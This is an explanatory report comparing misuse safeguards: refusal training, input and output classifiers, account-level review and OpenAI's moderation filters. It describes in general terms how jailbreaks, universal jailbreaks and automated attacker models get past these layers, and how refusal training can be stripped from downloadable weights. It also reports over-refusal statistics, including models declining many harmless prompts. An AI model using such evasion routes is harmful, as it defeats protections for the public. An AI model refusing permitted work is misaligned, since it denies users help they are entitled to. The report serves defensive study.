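# Where to spend a safety budget against AI misuse: refusal training, input and output filters, and account-level detection

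## The four places to stop misuse and how to count their costs

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as writing malicious software, committing fraud or getting help with a chemical or biological weapon. Most people use the strongest AI systems as a service, either by typing messages into an app such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude or by having their software send messages through a programming interface. A large language model then writes the answer on computers the company controls. Because every message and answer passes through those computers, the company has several chances to stop a harmful exchange, each with its own cost.

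A developer can act against misuse at four main places, or layers. *Refusal training* makes the model decline harmful requests or answer them only in a safe form. An *input classifier* is a separate model that scores the user's message, and an *output classifier* scores the main model's answer. *Account-level detection* reviews an account's conversations together, usually after the user has received the answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses all four, along with identity checks and cash rewards for people who report weaknesses. A real developer has a limited budget, and how much to spend on each layer depends on what the layer can do about a harmful request and what it costs to run on all the harmless ones.

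### One request through the service

Suppose a user asks for help getting past the login page of a company's website and says the company hired them to test its security. Both professional testers and criminals do this kind of work. In its cybersecurity rules for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic writes that the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization, and this user has offered no proof of either.

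Refusal training happens before any such message arrives. People or other AI models rate the model's answers, and training on those ratings teaches it which requests to decline. When a request comes, the model can use the whole conversation to decide how to respond, and it can do more than comply or refuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to discuss violence for historical or educational purposes while leaving out operational instructions. Refusing also requires no separate system at the time of the request. But people find *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), training is the first line of defence but is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, and separate classifiers are now standard for the most capable models.

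An input classifier receives the complete message, and it can run before the main model starts or alongside it. OpenAI's toolkit for developers runs both at once by default. This shortens the user's wait, but the model may already have used computation or called a tool by the time the classifier flags a message. OpenAI advises developers to finish the check first when starting the model would be too costly or too risky.

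A flag can lead to several responses. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe blocks the request and logs the incident. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a gentler option, which is to steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that the model receives before the conversation). Another option is *fallback*, sending the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. All of these responses happen before there is an answer, so they can't take it into account. The answer may be harmless even if the question is alarming, or dangerous even if the question is vague.

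The output classifier can see the model's answer, but timing the check is difficult. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a page of developer documentation, the safe default is to complete all checks before the user sees anything, which makes the user wait longer. Chat services generally prefer *streaming*, where the answer appears piece by piece while the model is still writing it. The classifier must then judge unfinished text, which is harder than judging a complete message, as Kavumba and Wataoka (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React*. Repeatedly re-reading a growing answer also wastes computation, according to *From Judgment to Interference* (2025).

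*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by training a classifier to predict, after every token (a word or part of a word), whether the complete answer will be harmful. The classifier can reuse its earlier computation for each new prediction. If its score passes a threshold, the answer stops, but the user keeps the text already shown.

Some output classifiers, called *exchange classifiers*, also read the conversation that led to the answer. This helps when the answer makes sense only alongside the question. A *probe* is a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the text itself. Probes are attractive because monitors that read text can add considerable delay and computation.

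Account-level detection can show whether the user asked the same question yesterday about thirty other companies, which this single exchange would not reveal. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. At OpenAI, automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff then read it in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user along with the user's other accounts, or notify the police if they find an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI intends bans to be rare and describes a warning or a blocked answer as the typical response for its consumer services.

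Account-level detection can use more evidence than a check on a single exchange. It can also use a larger classifier because no user is waiting for the result, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives this as the reason offline monitors can outperform real-time ones. But the review usually comes too late to withhold the answer, and it needs a stable identifier that links a person's conversations. According to *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a determined adversary could try to escape by rotating between accounts, though the rotation may itself look anomalous, and stronger identity or payment checks would make new accounts harder to obtain.

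### Five kinds of cost

The first cost is engineering and training, which includes writing the rules, producing training examples, training the models and repairing them when new jailbreaks turn up. This cost depends little on traffic, so it weighs most on small services, but it can still be large. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

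Compute per exchange, by contrast, grows with every message. It is usually measured as *compute overhead*, the computation a safeguard adds as a share of what the main model uses. A *cascade* can reduce this overhead: a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more.

Delay is counted separately from compute, because a check that takes little compute can still hold up the answer. Sharma and colleagues' requirements for a practical safeguard include a short wait for the first token, support for streaming, reasonable compute and few false alarms.

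The fourth cost is blocking harmless users' requests. Some of these blocks are mistakes, but others are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, and calls this a *safety margin*. A wider margin lets through fewer harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

Finally, staff review flags, investigate accounts and hear appeals. Their workload grows with the number of flags, which may have very little to do with how many people misuse the service.

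These costs have no common unit, and they trade off against one another. For instance, a smaller classifier saves compute but may flag more harmless requests. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) handle this by capping the share of harmless traffic that a monitor may flag, then looking for the monitor that catches the most misuse under that cap. Account review also reduces privacy, a cost that fits none of the five kinds well. Anthropic required that it keep customers' data for 30 days so it could study jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the policy carries real costs with customers.

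### Why most flags are wrong

Because misuse is rare, most of the exchanges a classifier flags can be harmless, even if it catches nearly all the harmful ones. In an example with invented numbers, a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That proportion is the *base rate*, and it gives 100 harmful exchanges a day. A classifier flags 0.05% of all traffic, or 5,000 exchanges, and catches 95 of the harmful ones. The other 4,905 flagged exchanges are harmless.

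| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,905 | 9,994,995 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

The *flag rate* is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly, here 0.05%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless traffic that it flags, which is 4,905 out of 9,999,900, or about 0.049%. The two are nearly equal because nearly all the traffic is harmless. *Precision* is the share of flagged traffic that is in fact harmful:

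precision = (catch rate × base rate) / flag rate = (0.95 × 0.00001) / 0.0005 = 1.9%

So even if a classifier catches 95% of misuse and leaves more than 99.9% of harmless exchanges alone, about 98% of its flags are wrong. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, the day's flags take about 417 hours, or 52 people on eight-hour shifts. Whether 1.9% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Sending 4,905 harmless requests to a somewhat weaker model does limited damage. If every flag led to an automatic ban, about 52 harmless exchanges would result in bans for each exchange that involved misuse.

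Precision depends on the base rate as much as on the classifier. If misuse were ten times as common and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to about 16%. On a test set in which half the examples are harmful, it would exceed 99.9%. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark built to study it. They therefore avoid the popular F1 score, which combines precision with the catch rate, and instead report the share of misuse caught at a false positive rate below 10%. That cap is reasonable for comparing monitors, but a 10% rate on the traffic in this illustration would mean a million false flags a day.

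### Exchanges, sessions and accounts

There is a further complication, which is that Pramod and colleagues count whole runs of an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools), while other developers count single exchanges. These rates are not directly comparable. If a classifier flags 0.05% of exchanges, and flags fall independently, the chance that a session of 20 exchanges contains at least one is

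1 − (1 − 0.0005)^20 ≈ 1.0%

A classifier that flags one exchange in 2,000 will flag at least one exchange in about one of every 100 sessions, if each session has 20 exchanges. An account with 20 such sessions in a month has 400 exchanges and about an 18% chance of at least one flag.

Flags are probably not independent in real traffic. A microbiologist or a security engineer will set off a classifier repeatedly, while someone who asks for recipes may never do so. If flags cluster completely, so that every exchange in an affected session is flagged, the 5,000 daily flags fall on 250 of the 500,000 sessions, or 0.05%. Independent flags would reach nearly 5,000 sessions. The average rate per exchange is the same in both cases, but with clustering a small group of people finds the service close to useless. If a company publishes only the rate per exchange, readers can't tell how concentrated the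 flags are.

### Harm from one answer and harm in many steps

A single response can be enough to cause some harms. Pramod and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends stolen data to an outsider, where detection may not help once the message has gone out. They therefore count a monitor as successful only if its first flag comes after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the agent carries out the overall goal. When a user has split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, the median window is ten messages long.

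Other harm takes many steps, which gives every layer more chances to catch it. Anthropic's 2025 report assumes that a person without expert training who wanted to build a biological or chemical weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If a classifier caught only half of all harmful exchanges, each independently of the others, someone who needed one answer would get it unflagged half the time, while someone who needed 30 would get them all unflagged about once in a billion attempts.

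Clymer and colleagues express the value of safeguards against many-step harm as time. Let *Q* be the number of harmful requests a person would make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* the total time they must spend on evasion to get *r* requests answered. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where *p_pre* and *p_post* are the chances of success after a given time without and with safeguards. Someone who makes two requests a day and needs 40 would be done in 20 days. If evasion takes another 30, they reach on day 50 the chance of success they would otherwise have had on day 20, and many people will have given up by then. The model assumes that safeguards change nothing except the time required, which its authors treat as a simplification.

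The company can also use this time to respond. Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust its classifiers against a new jailbreak in 1 to 10 days, though fixing a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months. Clymer and colleagues allow their developer a month, and note that this would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough to cause harm. It is also unsure how clearly harms that need little guidance can be separated from those that need a lot, since a person might get a good plan in one short session and then carry it out over months without further help.

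### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

The once-in-a-billion figure assumed that each request had an independent chance of success. That assumption fails for a *universal jailbreak*, a single way of prompting that works on most harmful questions in a field. A person who has found one, or copied it from someone else, can get the remaining answers with little extra effort. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, *E(r)* rises steeply for the first request and then hardly at all. A *narrow* jailbreak unlocks only one specific behaviour, so the next step in the plan takes new work. Anthropic also distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only unlock answers within the safety margin that were probably harmless anyway.

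Sources differ on what counts as a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues require that it work reliably on the vast majority of questions in a domain and produce highly detailed answers. Clymer and colleagues require answers as good as those of a model without safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts any jailbreak that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain. A technique that produces vague answers to 80% of questions could meet the last definition but not the other two.

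In its draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic scores a jailbreak's breadth, how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how easily it turns into a working attack and how easily others could find it. Raters can also raise the final grade when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as one that reveals a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

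## Refusal training: from flat refusals to safe completions in GPT-5

A language model that has only been trained to predict text has no particular tendency to decline harmful requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards, usually in two stages.

The first is *supervised fine-tuning*, where the model learns from examples of good responses. People can write these examples, or a developer can generate them from a written policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI generates them. OpenAI attaches the relevant policy to a user's prompt, and a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before it answers) uses the policy to write a response. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model to produce the same thinking and answer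 without it. Each training step adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the example response more likely.

The second stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to many prompts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is usually another model, called a *reward model*. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on what the grader rewards, which OpenAI changed in 2025.

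### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI trained o3, its reasoning model from April 2025, to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues use two questions about setting off a firework composition from a distance to show how this can go wrong. Both questions ask for the same technical details, but o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

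The first question is *dual-use*, meaning the answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and it is unclear which the user has in mind. Many questions in biology and cybersecurity are like this. If the model can only comply or refuse, the people who write its policy must either block a lot of legitimate work or let some dangerous detail through.

*Safe completions*, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, move the decision from the request to the answer. The model learns three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for answer *i* is

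r_i = h_i × s_i

where *s_i* is a safety score from 0 (a severe or definite violation of the policy) to 1 (full compliance), and *h_i* is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives.

As an invented example, suppose a full answer to a dual-use question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, so its reward, the product of the two, is 0.1. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives the same reward. A general explanation that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6, so training pushes the model towards it. But an answer with slightly too much detail, scoring 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, would get 0.7, the highest reward of the four. A small violation can therefore increase the reward if it adds enough helpfulness, so the strictness of the policy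 depends on how low the safety grader scores small violations.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The test is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a usable procedure. If the user states an intent to cause harm, such as blowing up a building, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

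### Results on ordinary and dual-use questions

Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and varying only the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways too. They tested all four models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers per prompt. A reasoning model graded each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

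In the controlled comparison, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safety declined slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, but the researchers think these extra failures were probably of low severity. GPT-5 Thinking did better than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Some of that lead may come from GPT-5 being a stronger model, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the training method.

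The method seems most useful for making unsafe answers less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the two versions were equally safe, but the one with safe completions was about half a point more helpful.

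The largest gain in helpfulness, more than a full point, was on malicious prompts. But the scale gives a flat refusal 1 and a response that explains the risks 2, so a model can gain a point just by explaining why it refuses. An explanation can help a user whose request the model has misread, but it does little for the company if the user really is malicious.

OpenAI also recruited outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing its policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest ties. The reviewers therefore favored the same model as the automatic graders, though the difference in their safety ratings was small.

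These tests used prompts from ordinary users, most of whom were not adapting their wording to defeat the model. They also graded text, but an agent can do harm through its actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) examines how refusals can fail to transfer to agents, and OpenAI now tests agents separately. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests that score the model's actions as well as its final response.

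### Cheap to run, but hard on some harmless users

Almost all the cost of refusal training comes before launch, when the company pays for the policy, the examples, the graders and the computation. After launch, refusal training doesn't add a separate check that delays answers. The company also doesn't have to send the policy with every message, because the training examples leave out the policy text. A reasoning model may generate some extra text to reason about the policy, but a refusal is often shorter than the answer it replaces.

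Testing can be a large part of the initial cost. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 of these older Nvidia chips running for a year. The search covered the classifiers as well as the model, so only part of its cost belongs to refusal training.

The continuing drawback of refusal training is that the model declines some users' harmless requests. Researchers measure this *over-refusal* by sending the model harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and counting the refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on each of 5,914 such prompts from public tests, counting a refusal only if two judge models from different families agreed on it. The older tests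 were close to saturated, so they no longer distinguish current models very well.

Counting refusals also hides the difference between a polite partial answer and a lecture if both are labelled "refusal". *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead uses a five-level scale, from a direct answer to a shutdown in which the model rejects even safe, related requests. Its training method aims to reduce over-refusal by rewarding the model for helpful answers and for not refusing harmless prompts.

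Harder tests in a specialised field can still reveal large differences. OpenAI's biology results for four models, all without the separate classifiers, show what the user of each would have experienced:

| Share of responses | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe, on severe-risk prompts | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Safe, on dual-use prompts | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
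| Not over-refused, on benign prompts | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was the safest of the four models, but it refused about 30% of the benign prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1%, but it gave unsafe answers to 8.9% of dual-use prompts, roughly double GPT-5.4's 4.5%. However, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.2 on all three measures, so better training can improve both safety and usefulness. A developer then has to choose how much of the gain to put toward each.

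Other 2026 results are consistent with this. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved on GPT-5.6 in both respects.

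Progress has been slower for some models that take spoken input. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of harmless spoken questions that seem harmful, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Average over-refusal fell for every model when the researchers added a written description of the background, which suggests the models made poor use of the context in the recording.

Even if the model rarely refuses benign requests, users may still be blocked often. Anthropic expects the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some benign requests, and a test of the model alone would miss these blocks.

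### Models that people can download

When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download and run, it can't filter users' messages or review their accounts, because it no longer sees them. It can publish a classifier alongside the model, but a user who wants to misuse the model can leave the classifier off. Of the four layers, only refusal training stays with the model, because it is part of the weights.

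Refusal training is also fairly easy to remove. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 studies, lists further training as one class of attack that overwrites a model's safety training. Other attacks edit particular weights or the model's internal activations. According to the review, changes meant to make a model run more efficiently can also disable its safeguards, so a user might weaken them without intending to.

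Developers may be able to make refusals harder to remove. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on more varied openings for its refusals can weaken one attack, which deletes the internal pattern associated with refusing. Attackers can still use further training to try to remove refusals. Only one person has to succeed, since that person can share the altered copy. The developer can't recall that copy, whereas it can correct a hosted model for everyone at once.

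For downloadable weights, refusal training mainly stops people who use the model unmodified, which probably prevents a good deal of casual misuse. It offers much less protection against a capable group willing to spend time getting around it, and that is the most important threat for biological weapons.

### The case for paying for refusals first

The argument for funding refusal training first on a hosted service is that it costs almost nothing per exchange, adds no delay, and can offer a partial answer where a classifier would block the whole exchange. The main objection is that trained refusals fail under persistent attack. In Anthropic's tests of its first Constitutional Classifiers, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a Claude model that had no classifiers.

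Newer models do better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI says in the system card that it designed the prompts for similar tests to defeat earlier models. But half of those prompts came from an attacker model that played no part in Astra's training, so the improvement is probably not just memorisation of known attacks.

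Even 91.5% is not enough against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

A test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how completely a good jailbreak can defeat refusal training. Some jailbreaks disguise a request so heavily that the model's answers get worse, but OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak that barely affected them. With blocking switched off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when the jailbreak was used and 83.6% when it wasn't. With the safeguards switched on, the success rate with the jailbreak was 10.0%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI made further changes.

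Refusal training is also slow to update. A developer that finds a new jailbreak generally has to retrain the model to fix the refusals themselves, then check that nothing else has deteriorated. Separate classifiers are easier to adjust. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% two months after launch.

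Developers can partly change how a model refuses without retraining it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was trained with an adjustable refusal boundary, which OpenAI can make more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Developers can also change the model's standing instructions or steer its internal activations while it writes. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses activation steering to make refusals more constructive. But these methods can only adjust what the model has already learned to do.

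Even imperfect refusal training reduces the harm that gets past later layers, though it does little to reduce what those layers cost. In the service with 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, the output classifier catches 95% of harmful answers. If training leads the model to handle 90 of the 100 harmful requests safely, the classifier has only 10 harmful answers to catch and misses an average of 0.5 a day instead of 5.

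The company would still have to screen all 10 million exchanges, and the classifier would still raise roughly 4,900 false flags. Precision would fall from 1.9% to about 0.2%. Safe completions might remove some false flags by keeping alarming detail out of borderline answers, but none of the published results measure this.

The estimate of 0.5 also assumes that the two layers fail independently. If the five answers the classifier misses are among the ten that get past training, all five reach the user and the training prevents no additional harm. OpenAI therefore trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".

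Refusal training therefore deserves the first part of a developer's budget, because it handles ordinary harmful requests at almost no running cost. Spending more on it is harder to justify once the model handles those requests well, because the extra money goes towards resisting determined attackers. A classifier that the developer can adjust within days may be a better purchase for that purpose. A company that rents someone else's model faces a different decision, since the developer has already paid for the refusal training and the company can't retrain the model.

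## A general-purpose filter: OpenAI's moderation API

A company that builds its product on another developer's model can still add its own filter. One option is OpenAI's moderation API, which scores text and images for harmful content. It is free to use, according to OpenAI's current developer guide, *Moderation*. It can classify a model's inputs, outputs or both, as well as content unrelated to a language model.

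The API has 13 categories. Six are broad (harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence), and the other seven cover narrower forms of these, such as instructions for self-harm or threats. For each category, the API returns a yes-or-no flag and a confidence score from 0 to 1. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence.

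The developer decides how to respond to the scores. A film archive would probably ignore a high violence score, while a homework app for children might hide the picture. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy instead of blocking automatically. It also warns that the API may flag a model's refusal if it discusses the harmful request.

The moderation API is free, but developers still have to choose score thresholds, test them, and retest them when OpenAI updates the model, because the same text may get a different score. They also have to decide what to do when the API returns an error instead of scores. The API doesn't classify audio, and it automatically gives an image sent without text a score of 0 for hate, harassment and illicit advice, without really checking the image for them.

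### Finding enough harmful examples

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI built the first version of its moderation API in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They started with five categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and added a severe subcategory for each of the first three. They found that annotators without precise definitions relied on their own judgement and labelled inconsistently.

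Harmful content was rare in OpenAI's traffic. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, so someone labelling prompts at random would have to read about 2,500 to find one. OpenAI therefore used *active learning*, in which the current model's scores help determine which examples people label next. The model scored a large random sample of traffic, and OpenAI selected some examples at random to keep part of the training data close to real traffic, some because their scores were high, and some because they scored near 0.5, where the model was least certain. People labelled these examples, and OpenAI retrained the model and repeated the process.

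In an experiment with about 2,000 new labels per round, about 40% of the examples chosen this way were harmful in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen ones. The largest gain was for hateful threats. At the reported rates, a random batch of 2,000 would contain fewer than one on average, while a selected batch would contain about 13.

The rarity of harmful examples also makes bad labelling hard to notice, because an annotator who marks everything harmless will agree with an auditor almost every time. OpenAI therefore audited ten examples that annotators had labelled harmful in each category and ten that the model scored as probably harmful. It also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to look for labelling mistakes in the other half.

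A model can learn the wrong patterns even from correct labels. Earlier versions of OpenAI's moderation model, for example, confidently classified the phrase "black women." as hateful. OpenAI added 69,000 synthetic examples that paired negative descriptions with either groups of people or objects, such as a black blanket. This improved performance on hateful content but did not remove the bias. The model also performed poorly on misspellings and deliberately altered text, and only about 5% of its training data was not in English.

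None of the model's eight categories covered instructions for committing a crime or making a weapon. OpenAI had built the model mainly to find content that is harmful to read, rather than information that would help someone do harm.

### The current model

OpenAI has since added two categories for illicit advice, and its example for the broader one is "how to shoplift". The API still used its September 2024 model in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). That document reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, a measure that summarises precision across all catch rates and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

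The model scores 0.950 on sexual content and 0.875 on violence, but only 0.747 on illicit advice, 0.725 on violent illicit advice and 0.673 on instructions for self-harm. It seems weaker at recognising harmful instructions than offensive content. The comparison is rough, because this measure tends to be lower for categories that are rare in the test set. OpenAI ran these tests when it released the model, on the public data available then.

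### A filter that reads a written policy

The moderation API uses OpenAI's categories. A gaming forum can't add one for posts about cheating, and training its own classifier could require thousands of labelled examples. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two downloadable models intended for this kind of problem.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts the gpt-oss-safeguard models with traditional classifiers like those behind the moderation API. A traditional classifier learns from examples that people have labelled according to a policy, but never sees the policy itself, so the developer has to retrain it if the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies a written policy along with the content. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict, and the developer can read the reasoning and revise the policy.

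OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. The first required each model to apply several policies at once. The other two measured F1 scores on the public test set from the 2022 moderation paper and on ToxicChat, a set of user queries to an open-source chatbot. Safety Reasoner is OpenAI's internal version of the gpt-oss-safeguard approach.

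| Model | All policies correct | 2022 test set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

A model gets credit in the first column only if it applies every policy correctly, so even a fairly accurate model's score can look poor. If there were ten policies, a model that independently judged each one correctly 92.6% of the time would score about 46%. It is more useful to compare the larger filter with gpt-oss-120b, the general model OpenAI made it from. Training that model to apply policies raised its score by almost 14 points, to slightly above that of GPT-5 Thinking.

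The main drawback is the compute required. According to OpenAI's model card, the larger model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, fits on a single H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) and uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. That is small for a language model, but it has to write out its reasoning for every item it checks. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. If the main model used all the rest, safety reasoning added up to about 19% to the main model's compute.

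OpenAI reduces this cost by using Safety Reasoner as the second stage of a cascade, and sometimes by running it after the user has the answer. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Having a model read the policy therefore makes most sense when a rule is new or changes often, or when the company has few examples.

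### Tests by outside researchers

None of these figures measures how well the filter works when someone tries to get past it. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, used the moderation API to filter both the inputs and outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They attacked it with another model that repeatedly rewrote each harmful request based on the target's responses. Without a filter, the attack succeeded on 88% of requests. With the API filtering both inputs and outputs, it still succeeded on more than half, and the system refused many more harmless questions that sound dangerous.

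The attack could try up to 45 times per request, and Yeo and colleagues counted a success if any attempt produced an answer with the maximum harm score. If attempts were independent, a 1.5% chance of success on each would be enough for a success rate of about 50% per request. The filter may therefore have stopped most attempts, but an automated attacker can easily send 45 messages.

The API did much better in a test on hateful content, one of its original categories. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) embedded 94 pieces of hateful content in harmless text and asked models to perform harmless tasks on it. With the API in place, fewer than 5.3% of each model's responses were harmful. With Llama Guard, Meta's open moderation model, the figure exceeded 30% for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Checking the text in smaller chunks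 brought the API's figure below 1.1%.

The API can miss almost all harmful content outside its own categories. In *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers harmful content in specialised fields, the API scored between 0% and 2%, while Llama Guard scored between 24% and 66%. The API probably scored this low because it had no suitable category, not because it misclassified the text. On older public tests, its F1 score was 79.0% on OpenAI's own moderation data but 25.4% on ToxicChat, where gpt-oss-safeguard scores almost 80%. *ExpGuard* cites the 2022 paper for the API, so its results may not reflect the current model.

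### Specialised filters or general models

A company could also skip the specialised filter and ask a general language model whether each message is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compared the two approaches on a benchmark called BELLS and concluded that none of the five commercial filters it tested was good enough for high-stakes use. General models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 did better than the filters when given a one-sentence instruction.

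BELLS used 990 direct prompts, divided equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised by jailbreaks. Avoiding false positives on harmless direct prompts made up half of the overall score, and catching direct and disguised harmful prompts made up a quarter each. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that two of the filters caught none of the direct prompts in some highly dangerous categories. Some filters were recognising the form of a jailbreak, so they would flag a request for a hot chocolate recipe written in that form.

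Part of the gap came from testing tools on tasks they weren't designed for. Some of the products were jailbreak detectors, and BELLS also tested them on plain harmful questions because a deployed filter would face both. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger follow-up with 33 systems, tested each specialised filter only on its primary task. It used 1,400 prompts, 300 of them harmless and the rest from 11 categories of harm, and 1,300 prompts paired with answers.

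On direct requests, which were plainly harmful and used no jailbreak, the best specialised filters had caught up with general models. Qwen3Guard, an open model with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.9% of them. On average, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught about 89% and OpenAI's free moderation API only about 74%, so the API missed roughly five times as many requests as Qwen3Guard.

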